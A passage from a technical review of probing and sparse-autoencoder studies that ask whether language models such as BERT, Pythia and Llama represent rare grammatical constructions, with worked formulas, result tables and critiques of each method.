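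They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later masked model. They trained the probe only on short sentences and used different nouns, verbs, adverbs and numerals in the training and test sentences. From the third layer on, the probe could separate true instances from distractors in all three models. DeBERTa did best and BERT worst. But the probe may have relied on a representation of just two adjacent words, since every true instance contains a comparative followed directly by "the" and no distractor does.

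Weissweiler and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 9,710 true instances and 533 lookalikes from C4, a large collection of web text. The test sentences used sequences of word classes that did not appear in training. Accuracy was at least 80% from the middle layers on, but it was already above chance in the first layers, where differences in vocabulary probably helped. The individual probes used few sentences, for example 10 for training and 5 for testing at each sentence length.

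Models that recognized the form could not necessarily use its meaning. Weissweiler and colleagues gave them short passages that opened with two comparative correlatives, such as "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are." They then added that Terry was stronger than John, and compared the probabilities of "faster" and "slower" in a final sentence comparing Terry with John. They also reversed the order of the first two sentences, and swapped the adjectives to make "slower" the right answer.

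| Model | Accuracy, wrong answer mentioned last | Accuracy, right answer mentioned last | Right in only one version when the adjectives are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 37% | 67% | 73% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56% | 68% | 79% |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47% | 49% | 82% |

BERT tended to repeat whichever adjective came last, and all three models often gave the same adjective the higher probability whether it was right or wrong. To correct for these biases, the researchers divided each adjective's probability by its average probability in passages without the necessary information. They concluded that the models still did not perform clearly above chance, which is 50%.

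RoBERTa-large is a partial exception. With one of the corrections, it scored about 70% on each version of the adjectives. Going by the reported figures, it was right in both versions for about 41% of the items and wrong in both for only 2%, so some information from the first two sentences must have affected its answers. That information could have been fairly superficial, since the right answer is always the adjective that shares a sentence with "stronger".

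### Constructions that nobody knows

In all these studies, linguists decided in advance which construction to look for. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, asked whether the same methods would also confirm a construction that doesn't exist. They collected 100 English sentences for each of five clause types, such as simple transitives and passives. Probes on the activations of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, distinguished the real types with F-scores between 0.88 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

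Next, the researchers used an automatic clustering method to divide each type into two groups, and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. The F-scores were even higher, from 0.94 to 0.99, but the researchers could make no grammatical sense of the groups. For example, "You can change the color of a control" was in one group and "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas" was in the other. A linguist who had proposed this division would have taken the score as strong support for it.

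The high scores are less surprising than they look, because the clusters came from the same activations that the probe then classified. The method, k-means, assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, $c_1$ and $c_2$. A vector $h$ belongs to the first group if

$$\lVert h - c_1 \rVert^2 < \lVert h - c_2 \rVert^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2(c_2 - c_1) \cdot h < \lVert c_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert c_1 \rVert^2$$

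The right-hand version is a flat boundary, the kind a linear probe can find. Any cloud of points would give a similar result, with or without hidden constructions. The noun-preposition-noun studies avoid this circularity because people supplied the labels.

Dunn and Eida also asked GPT-4 to pick which three of six sentences were instances of made-up patterns like the "Reverted Focus construction". All six were of the same clause type, yet GPT-4's groupings were 90% to 95% consistent across prompts. This number is hard to interpret too. With 100 prompts of six sentences drawn from a pool of 100, a given pair of sentences appears together 0.3 times on average. Most pairs that appear together do so only once, so GPT-4 can't group them inconsistently. Unless the researchers excluded these pairs, random choices would also have scored highly.

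The experiments therefore don't establish that models have learned non-existent constructions. But Dunn and Eida's broader objection still holds. A probe can show that activations differ between two sets of sentences without showing that the difference is a construction, because topic, style or sentence length could separate the sets just as well. A researcher who has tested only the expected division won't notice other ones.

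### Probe accuracy and minimal pairs

If probes measure the grammatical knowledge a model uses, models with better probe scores should also do better on minimal pairs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used probes to recover the full dependency tree of a sentence, which links each word to the word it depends on, rather than to detect a single construction.

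In "The lion ate the gazelle", "lion" is one link away from "ate" and two from "gazelle". The best-known probe of this kind, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. One then builds the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counts how many of its links are correct. Agarwal and colleagues trained this probe and two variants on newspaper text, chose the best layer in each model, and applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

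Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The other two probes explained even less. The relationship was also not significant for subject-verb agreement or filler-gap dependencies, although both depend heavily on sentence structure. In the hardest tests of these two, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link between subject and verb. Whether the probe found that link matched whether the model got the same pair right only 40% to 60% of the time.

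The one exception was agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents, where scores from two of the three probes were significantly related to accuracy. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax, and its scores were strongly correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms. Because the study compared many phenomena, an isolated correlation is weak evidence of a syntactic mechanism.

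A sample of 32 models could easily miss a modest relationship, and a probe for one construction might predict behaviour on that construction better than a probe for whole trees does. Still, the result agrees with the review by Graichen and colleagues, in which probe scores were also only weakly related to how well models behaved.

### One direction for grammaticality

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed for something closer to the judgement that minimal pairs measure, namely whether a sentence is grammatical at all. They used an even simpler probe, with no weights to optimize. It takes the average activation for grammatical sentences and subtracts the average for ungrammatical ones:

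$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

Once the activations are centred on zero, the probe classifies a sentence with activation vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. Li and Kim applied it to the final layer of 25 causal models, usually at the sentence's closing punctuation mark. They counted a probe as successful if it was at least five percentage points more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant. This criterion is lenient, since a probe could meet it with an accuracy below 60%.

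The direction was calculated from sentences in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested on BLiMP. The direction succeeded on 13% of the 67 sentence patterns in the smallest model (14 million parameters) and 94% in the largest (14 billion).

To test how far a direction carries over between phenomena, the researchers calculated one from each of 40 BLiMP patterns and tested it on all 40. On average, 56% of the combinations succeeded, and in Llama-3.1-8B 94% did. Leaving out combinations from the same phenomenon lowered the rate by only about two points, so a direction learned from verb agreement, for instance, often helps with unrelated errors. The overlap is incomplete, since accuracy was on average 7% higher when both patterns came from the same phenomenon, and 14% higher at the word where the error first becomes apparent.

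Ungrammatical sentences are usually also improbable, so the direction might have reflected only probability. Li and Kim therefore recalculated it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Directions for grammaticality worked on other contrasts, such as plausible and implausible events, in only 11% of combinations. The direction seems to combine grammaticality with a more general kind of acceptability.

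Li and Kim also used the direction to choose the better sentence in each minimal pair. In small models, this method was up to 13 points less accurate than comparing the sentences' probabilities, but in some larger models it was up to 7 points more accurate. Some grammatical contrasts were clearer in the activations of nearly all models, and others were clearer in the probabilities. Even a probe for grammaticality therefore doesn't simply reproduce a model's behaviour.

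A general direction of this kind complicates the search for rare constructions. A probe that separates "a beautiful five days" from the scrambled "a five beautiful days" might be detecting the AANN or just a grammatical error. The same doubt applies to the rearranged phrases in the English noun-preposition-noun study, although nobody has shown that BERT has such a direction. Distractors like "plastic to plastic" avoid the problem because they are grammatical.

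## How are sparse-autoencoder features for a construction found?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without labels, so researchers have to identify after training which ones respond to a construction. They run a language model on sentences that contain the construction and on matched sentences that don't, then pick out the latents whose values differ most. This method has found convincing latents for common categories such as number and tense. It has also found candidates for less common patterns, such as clefts, but nobody has shown in these searches that the model uses them.

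### What an SAE computes

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of latent values $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines the value of one latent, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The two $b$ terms are constants. In one common version, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, training minimizes

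$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, a penalty that pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few latents. This assumes that a large body of text contains many concepts but any one passage contains only a few. Decoder directions normally have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

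An SAE with the three overlapping directions from the earlier superposition example can perfectly rebuild an activation equal to $f_2$ with $z = (0, 1, 0)$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the error is 0 and the sparsity penalty is 0.1, so the total loss is 0.1. Lowering the active latent to 0.95 reduces the loss to $0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.0975$. The penalty therefore makes latent values too small. Many newer SAEs drop it and instead keep only the $K$ largest latents for each token, setting the rest to zero.

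The loss does not refer to grammar, so training produces a latent for the AANN only if it helps reconstruct activations. Training may instead merge the AANN with a more common pattern or leave it out.

### Searching with matched sentences

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) searched for latents for 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. It used an SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and each SAE kept 128 latents active at a time.

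Their dataset has 50 sentence pairs for each phenomenon. Volunteers wrote five pairs by hand, used a language model to expand them to 50, and then edited the results. Each pair consists of a sentence with the phenomenon and a counterfactual version, which removes the phenomenon with the smallest possible edit. For example, changing "is eaten" to "eats" removes a passive. The counterfactual should be grammatical and keep roughly the same meaning. For the AANN, a suitable counterfactual to "a beautiful five days" would be "five beautiful days", since scrambling the words would also make the phrase ungrammatical.

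The basic score for latent $k$ is the average difference in its activation $a_k$ between the two sentences:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_k(s_i^{+}) - a_k(s_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $s_i^{+}$ contains the phenomenon and $s_i^{-}$ is its counterfactual. Jing and colleagues kept the quarter of latents with the largest differences in either direction. They then treated each latent as on or off, depending on whether it reached a threshold, and calculated two probabilities:

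$$\text{PS} = P(\text{on in } s^{+} \mid \text{off in } s^{-}), \qquad \text{PN} = P(\text{off in } s^{-} \mid \text{on in } s^{+})$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding the phenomenon turns the latent on, and the probability of necessity (PN) measures how often removing it turns the latent off. The final score is their harmonic mean, $2\,\text{PS}\cdot\text{PN}/(\text{PS}+\text{PN})$, which is low if either is low.

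Suppose a latent changes from off to on in 40 of 50 pairs, stays off in 5, stays on in 4 and changes from on to off in 1. It is off in 45 of the counterfactuals, so PS is 40/45, or 0.89. It is on in 44 of the sentences with the phenomenon, so PN is 40/44, or 0.91, and the final score is 0.90.

Jing and colleagues define the threshold as the latent's median activation over the corpus. If a latent is inactive in most of the corpus, its median is zero and every sentence reaches the threshold. The definition therefore works only when a large share of the sentences contain the phenomenon, as in a set of matched pairs.

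GPT-4o then classified the ten best latents in each layer by whether they matched the phenomenon. Three linguists checked 290 of these classifications and agreed with 279. They rejected ten latents that GPT-4o had classified as matches and accepted one that it had not.

### How good the matches are

The selected latents had an average final score of 0.82 for English syntax and 0.75 for English morphology. These averages are somewhat inflated, because Jing and colleagues apparently chose and scored the latents on the same sentences.

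They also checked a few latents on related phenomena. A latent for intransitive verbs was active in 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs, and in none of the 80 sentences for each of four other kinds of verb. A latent for the past tense was active in all 80 of its own sentences and in none of those with suffixes such as "-er" or "-ing". These latents are therefore unlikely to respond to verbs or suffixes in general, but "-er" does not closely resemble the past tense. A comparable test for the AANN would need phrases like "a beautiful five-bedroom house".

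The quality of the pairs matters more than the formula. One pair for verbal suffixes contrasts "He was able to stabilize the situation" with "He was able to stable the situation". The second sentence is ungrammatical, contrary to the dataset's guidelines, so a latent could separate the pair by responding to grammatical English rather than to the suffix. Another pair tests "be" as a linking verb by replacing "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse", but a latent that responds to any use of the word "was" would also separate that pair.

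GPT-4o's inspection might miss such mistakes because it covered only each latent's activations on the matched sentences. A latent's strongest examples in ordinary text could show that it also responds to something unrelated. The linguists' agreement confirms that GPT-4o interpreted the activation patterns sensibly, but it doesn't show how the latents behave in ordinary text.

The list of English phenomena contains several uncommon ones:

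- cleft sentences, such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate"
- extraposition, as in "It is surprising that he left", where "it" stands in for a clause at the end
- optatives, which express a wish, as in "May you live long"
- middle verbs, as in "The book reads easily"
- object expletives, as in "I find it odd that he left"

It does not contain the AANN, "let alone" or the comparative correlative. Jing and colleagues report scores averaged over whole areas of linguistics, so readers can't tell from them whether these uncommon patterns did worse than plurals or passives.

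In an analysis of 50 English sentences, latents assigned to extraposition were among the most active in layers 0 to 2, those for clefts in layers 3 to 8, and those for optatives in layers 9 to 16. The early position of extraposition is suspicious because recognizing the construction requires connecting "it" with a clause several words later. A latent that responds to "it", or to common sequences such as "it is", could explain the result.

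### Suppressing and amplifying latents

Jing and colleagues tested whether the latents affect the model's output by changing the latents' values while the model generated text. They set a latent to 10 to amplify it or to 0 to suppress it. GPT-4o then judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent than in the unmodified output. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen latents from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of successful changes.

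| Phenomenon | Amplified | Random control | Suppressed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Amplifying the chosen latent always worked better than amplifying random ones. Suppressing it had a clear effect only for politeness, and for similes, suppressing random latents worked better. With 50 trials, a difference of four points is two texts. Jing and colleagues suggest that several latents contribute to each phenomenon, so others compensate when one is suppressed. But amplifying up to four related latents together for similes and politeness brought little improvement over the controls.

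GPT-4o judged the effects of changing a single latent because people couldn't easily see them. Amplifying a past-tense latent produced many more past-tense verbs, but the text was incoherent. Successful amplification shows that a direction can push the model towards a phenomenon, but not that the model normally relies on it. None of these experiments involved clefts, optatives or any of the other uncommon constructions, so the evidence linking latents to those constructions is only correlational.

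### Number, gender and tense

Evidence for common grammatical categories is much better. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

They trained a probe for each category in each language and estimated how strongly every latent influenced the probe's output, rather than comparing average activations. They kept the 32 most influential latents for each probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Different categories shared far fewer latents, 14% on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 41%, which makes sense because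 many words, such as French "il", mark both at once.

When Brinkmann and colleagues set all the latents shared by at least two languages to zero, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents reduced it to 64%, so a small set of latents carried most of the information the probes used.

That experiment tests the probes and not the model's own predictions, so the researchers also changed single latents while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one latent was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other grammatical categories. For some categories, one latent was often not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, and strong changes sometimes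 produced nonsense. Some latents that strongly influenced a probe had little influence on the translation.

Number and tense are close to an ideal case for an SAE because they occur in almost every sentence and many languages mark them on several words. A latent for plurals helps reconstruct far more activations than a latent for "let alone" does. Success with common categories shows that the search can find abstract grammatical latents, but it is weak evidence that every rare construction has one.

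### Do models have latents for broken rules?

A model might also have latents that activate when a sentence breaks a grammatical rule. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched for such latents using BLiMP's minimal pairs. They subtracted each latent's average activation on the grammatical sentences from its average on the ungrammatical ones, and selected the latents with the largest differences. They did not look for latents that are more active on grammatical sentences, as a latent for well-formed AANNs would be.

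They tested GPT-2 small, three Gemma-3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, at four depths in each network. They set the selected latents to zero, compared the effect with that of removing random latents, and required three results in the same layer:

- **Effect on violations:** ungrammatical sentences become more probable.
- **Stability:** grammatical sentences keep almost the same probability.
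- **Preference:** the change favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

The table shows how many of BLiMP's 13 phenomena met each criterion, including its statistical test, in at least one layer.

| Model | Effect on violations | Stability | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
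| Gemma-3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Only one phenomenon in one model passed every test, and no latent worked for all the phenomena. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models probably have no unified set of violation detectors. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 latents raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so those latents seem to lower the probability of both.

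The preference criterion is stricter than its description, which makes the negative result a little less decisive. Hardy and Padó's formula requires ungrammatical sentences to be more probable on average than grammatical ones after the latents are removed, so it isn't enough for them to gain more than the grammatical ones do. In GPT-2, agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books") fails the criterion even though ungrammatical sentences gained 0.19 and grammatical ones only 0.05. The stability criterion doesn't have this problem, and most phenomena fail it too.

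These results are compatible with Li and Kim's finding that one direction distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across much of BLiMP. Such a direction can combine small contributions from many latents, and it can separate sentences without influencing the model's predictions. Hardy and Padó say that their score may have missed the right latents, that the SAEs may have merged them with others, or that the information may be spread over several layers.

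### Discovering constructions without a list

All these searches start from a list of known phenomena, but *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) doesn't need one. It finds groups of words that one language model predicts better than another does.

Tjuatja and Neubig represented each word in about 80 million words of text as a vector of 770 numbers. The first 768 came from Longformer, a separate model that represents words in context, and the last two were the probabilities that the two models being compared gave to the word. Because two numbers would have little influence among so many, they increased the weight of the probabilities to 70% of the vector's total magnitude. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on these vectors.

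For each latent, the researchers collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most. They kept the group if the typical difference between the two models was large enough, either in absolute terms or as a ratio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed and checked a description of each group, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad ones.

Some of the groups resemble uncommon constructions. In each of these cases, a model with additional training for chat or human preferences did better than its base version:

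| Group | Better model | Median gain in probability | Words with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so much the" plus a comparative | OLMo 2 7B, preference-trained | 0.58 | 100% |
| "have a word with" | OLMo 2 7B, preference-trained | 0.24 | 100% |
| Dismissive commands with "with" | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.30 | 100% |
| "were" in hypotheticals, usually after "if you" | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.14 | 76% |

"So much the better" is especially interesting because, like the comparative correlative, it contains "the" followed by a comparative. The preference-trained OLMo model predicted the whole text considerably worse than its base version did, so the average score would have hidden this advantage.

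These four were exceptions among the 35 groups from the two comparisons. Many of the others were about formatting or particular documents, such as double commas in parish registers and references to Project Gutenberg files. Different random starting points also produced partly different groups.

BehaviorBox finds differences in behaviour between two models, but its SAE never receives their activations, so its latents are not features of either model. It can identify "so much the" as worth a closer look, but a researcher would then need to search inside the OLMo models. The method also uses only words that occurred in the text. A model that predicted a comparative too readily after "so much the" would get credit for the correct cases without a penalty for the wrong ones, so the next step should include distractors.

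### One latent or a combination

Even a good candidate for an AANN latent might represent a combination of simpler properties. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a general account of how activations could encode such combinations. They treat a sentence as a set of fillers, such as the words "actor" and "chef", each bound to a role, such as subject or object. If $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the activation is approximately

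$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. The operation vec flattens this matrix into one long vector, which $W$ and $b$ convert into an activation.

Suppose that "actor" and "subject" both have the vector (1, 0), and "chef" and "object" both have (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, two sentences with the same words then have different matrices:

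$$\text{The actor will see the chef: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{The chef will see the actor: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a sentence's matrix by the subject vector gives the matrix's first column, which is the vector for "actor" in the first sentence and for "chef" in the second. The dot product of that column with the vector for "actor" is 1 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. These two steps give a latent for "actor as subject" using only separate vectors for the word and the role.

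Zhang and McCoy used this method to construct SAEs for six models, with one latent for each pairing of a word and a role. The constructed SAEs accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation in the activations. At least 95% of the time, their latents were more active on a sentence with the matching pairing than on one without it. For ordinary SAEs trained without labels, that figure ranged from 73% to 98%. A latent can therefore have internal structure even if it is a single unit in the dictionary.

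The test sentences all followed the template "the [occupation] will [verb] the [occupation]", and the researchers chose the roles themselves. They didn't test any rare construction, but their account suggests that a model could encode "a beautiful five days" without a dedicated AANN latent, by representing "a" in an article role, "beautiful" in a role before a numeral, and so on.

A simpler calculation leads to the same concern. Imagine three latents, for a singular article, an adjective directly before a numeral, and a plural noun, each with a value of 1 when its property is present in a phrase and 0 otherwise. Then

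$$\text{ReLU}(z_{\text{article}} + z_{\text{adjective}} + z_{\text{noun}} - 2)$$

is 1 if all three are present and 0 if any is missing. A probe could detect the AANN from the sum alone, even if the SAE has no latent for it. Conversely, an SAE might learn a latent that does nothing more than compute this sum.

Showing that a construction has its own representation would require showing that a candidate latent adds something to these parts. Phrases like "a blue five pencils" would help because they have the same three properties as the acceptable "a beautiful five days". A latent that responds only to the acceptable phrase must therefore also depend on the adjective's meaning or on how it combines with the noun. That dependence could still come from another simple latent, such as one for colour words, so the comparison would need to include such latents too.

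### Are SAEs better than simpler methods?

Training an SAE is worthwhile only if it does something that a probe or the model's own neurons can't do as well. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs performed worse than simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the activations, even with few examples, very unequal classes or incorrect labels. The test with few examples is the most relevant to rare constructions.

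Wu and colleagues tested how well an SAE detected 500 concepts in another model. Four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, did better. Prompting and additional training also worked better than the SAE for making a model's output include a concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

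The detection results differ because the latents summarize the activation, and a classifier trained on them can't use any information lost in the summary. A probe trained on the original activation still has access to that information.

Peng and colleagues reply that these evaluations test the wrong use of SAEs, because in all of them the researcher supplies the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that aren't known beforehand, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. A probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts. They also mention newer results in which SAEs compete better on known concepts.

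Applied to grammar, this argument favours BehaviorBox over most of the other searches. A probe with good distractors is probably better than an SAE at detecting a construction that linguists have already described, such as "let alone". An SAE would be more valuable if it found a pattern that nobody had thought to test. But as Dunn and Eida pointed out, a group can be statistically clear and make no grammatical sense. A discovered construction would still need to be tested with new words, distractors and an intervention.

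Individual neurons are a more direct alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They used four types of sentence that require subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each circuit $C$, they replaced the values of all components outside it with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

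$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when every component has been replaced. If $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with every component replaced, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. Removing only the circuit should eliminate the preference for the correct verb.

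About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, roughly the same number as with SAE latents. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of each feed-forward network. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside the network, just before the step that mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's influence more accurately. Because neurons are part of the model, using them also avoids reconstruction error.

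This weakens the usual argument that researchers need SAEs because neurons are too entangled, but it doesn't show that single neurons represent grammatical properties. Two hundred neurons can jointly control agreement while each also responds to other things, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of a useful size still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Subject-verb agreement is also one of the most frequent patterns in English, so a circuit for a rare construction like "a beautiful five days" could look quite different.

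## Why does rarity make such features hard to find and easy to misjudge?

A latent for a rare construction lowers an SAE's training loss very little, so training tends to produce latents for common patterns instead. Rarity also makes the latents that do appear harder to evaluate, because one that looks almost perfect on a balanced set of test sentences can be wrong 99 out of every 100 times it activates in ordinary text. Most experiments on rare features concern physics articles, biographies or photographs of birds, so applying their results to grammar is an inference.

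### Frequency in the training loss

SAE training minimizes the average loss over all the tokens in its training text. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, a latent that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and reduces the error on each of them by $g$, improves the average by about

$$p \times g$$

A pattern that occurs once in 1,000 tokens, with a gain of 1 each time, adds an average of 0.001 per token. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens adds only 0.0001, even with a gain of 100. Because the dictionary has a fixed number of latents, the common pattern is more likely to get one.

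The SAE also has few examples to learn from. In 400 million tokens, a one-in-a-million construction occurs about 400 times. AANNs are more common, at about 24 per million. But none of Mahowald's 200 examples had an adjective like "beautiful", so 400 million tokens probably contain fewer than about 150 such AANNs.

Learning from each example is slower too, as Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. An update to a latent's decoder direction is proportional to the latent's value, so tokens on which the latent is inactive contribute nothing. If $d$ is the current direction, $d^*$ the correct one and $\eta$ the learning rate, the average update is roughly

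$$\eta\, p\, (d^* - d)$$

For the same error, a feature that is 1,000 times rarer moves towards its correct direction 1,000 times more slowly. Common optimizers partly compensate for this by rescaling the updates. Vafaii and colleagues' SAE, BeFOND, divides the update by an estimate of the feature's frequency, which cancels $p$.

On synthetic data with known features, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false positives. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, it needed about 6 million training tokens to match the concept detection of SAEs trained on 8 billion. BeFOND also calculates its latent values differently from an ordinary SAE, so the correction for frequency may explain only part of the Gemma result, and neither experiment involved grammar.

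### Dead latents, splitting and absorption

A latent is dead if it is zero on every token. ReLU then passes no training signal back to it, so it normally stays at zero and wastes its place in the dictionary. Some training methods add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. A working latent for a rare construction can look dead in testing. If the construction occurs on average once per million tokens, its latent has a 37% chance of staying at zero throughout a million tokens of test text.

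Feature splitting happens when several narrow latents replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover. A latent for numbers might stop responding to dates once another latent covers them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for words starting with S that responds to 95% of them and fails on the rest for no obvious reason.

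Both problems could occur with the AANN, although nobody has reported either. With splitting, an SAE might have separate latents for common types such as "a mere five days", "a whopping 200 pages" and "an estimated 300 people", but none for the AANN in general. With absorption, it might have an AANN latent that responds to "a beautiful five days" but not to "a mere five days". A researcher who tested only phrases with "mere" would wrongly conclude that the SAE had no general AANN latent.

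The sparsity penalty encourages this, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R*. Suppose the activation for "a mere five days" has a component of length 3 in a general AANN direction and a component of length 4 in a perpendicular direction specific to "mere". Two separate latents would have values of 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7 (times $\lambda$). A single latent pointing in the combined direction would reconstruct the same activation with a value of

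$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

The single combined latent adds less to the sparsity penalty than two separate latents, so training tends to switch the general one off for this phrase. Training also favors the combined latent in an SAE that allows only $K$ active latents per token, because it takes one place instead of two.

This calculation applies to both common and rare constructions. But absorption leaves the general latent with only the less frequent cases, which further reduces its already small contribution to the loss. Jin and colleagues propose an extra penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions, and report that it reduces splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction.

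### Training on selected text

A larger dictionary would leave more room for rare features, but it might have to be enormous. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained very large SAEs and found latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. They suggested that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take a billion latents. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) instead makes rare concepts more common in the SAE's training text.

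They start with a general SAE and a small set of examples from the target subject. A retrieval system searches a large corpus for similar passages, and they train the SAE further on those. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 14 times in that much ordinary text, but about 13,900 times in the retrieved text if retrieval made it 1,000 times more common.

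Muhamed and colleagues found that retrieval by similarity of meaning worked better than retrieval by shared words, especially when they tested the SAE on a different kind of physics text. Reusing the original examples many times improved results on similar text but worsened them on other text, a sign of overfitting.

They also changed the objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it can neglect a few badly reconstructed examples. The tilted version gives more weight to large losses. For $N$ examples with losses $L_i$, it minimizes

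$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is close to 0, and it approaches the largest loss when $t$ is very large. Suppose three common examples each have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 2, and using it gives each example 25% of the influence on the next update. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 3.67 and the rare example has 95% of the influence. A mislabelled or garbled example with a large loss would get the same extra weight.

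SAEs trained on the retrieved text had latents associated with more of the rare physics words, and tilting raised that number further. The tilted latents also tended to respond more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as better recall but less precise control.

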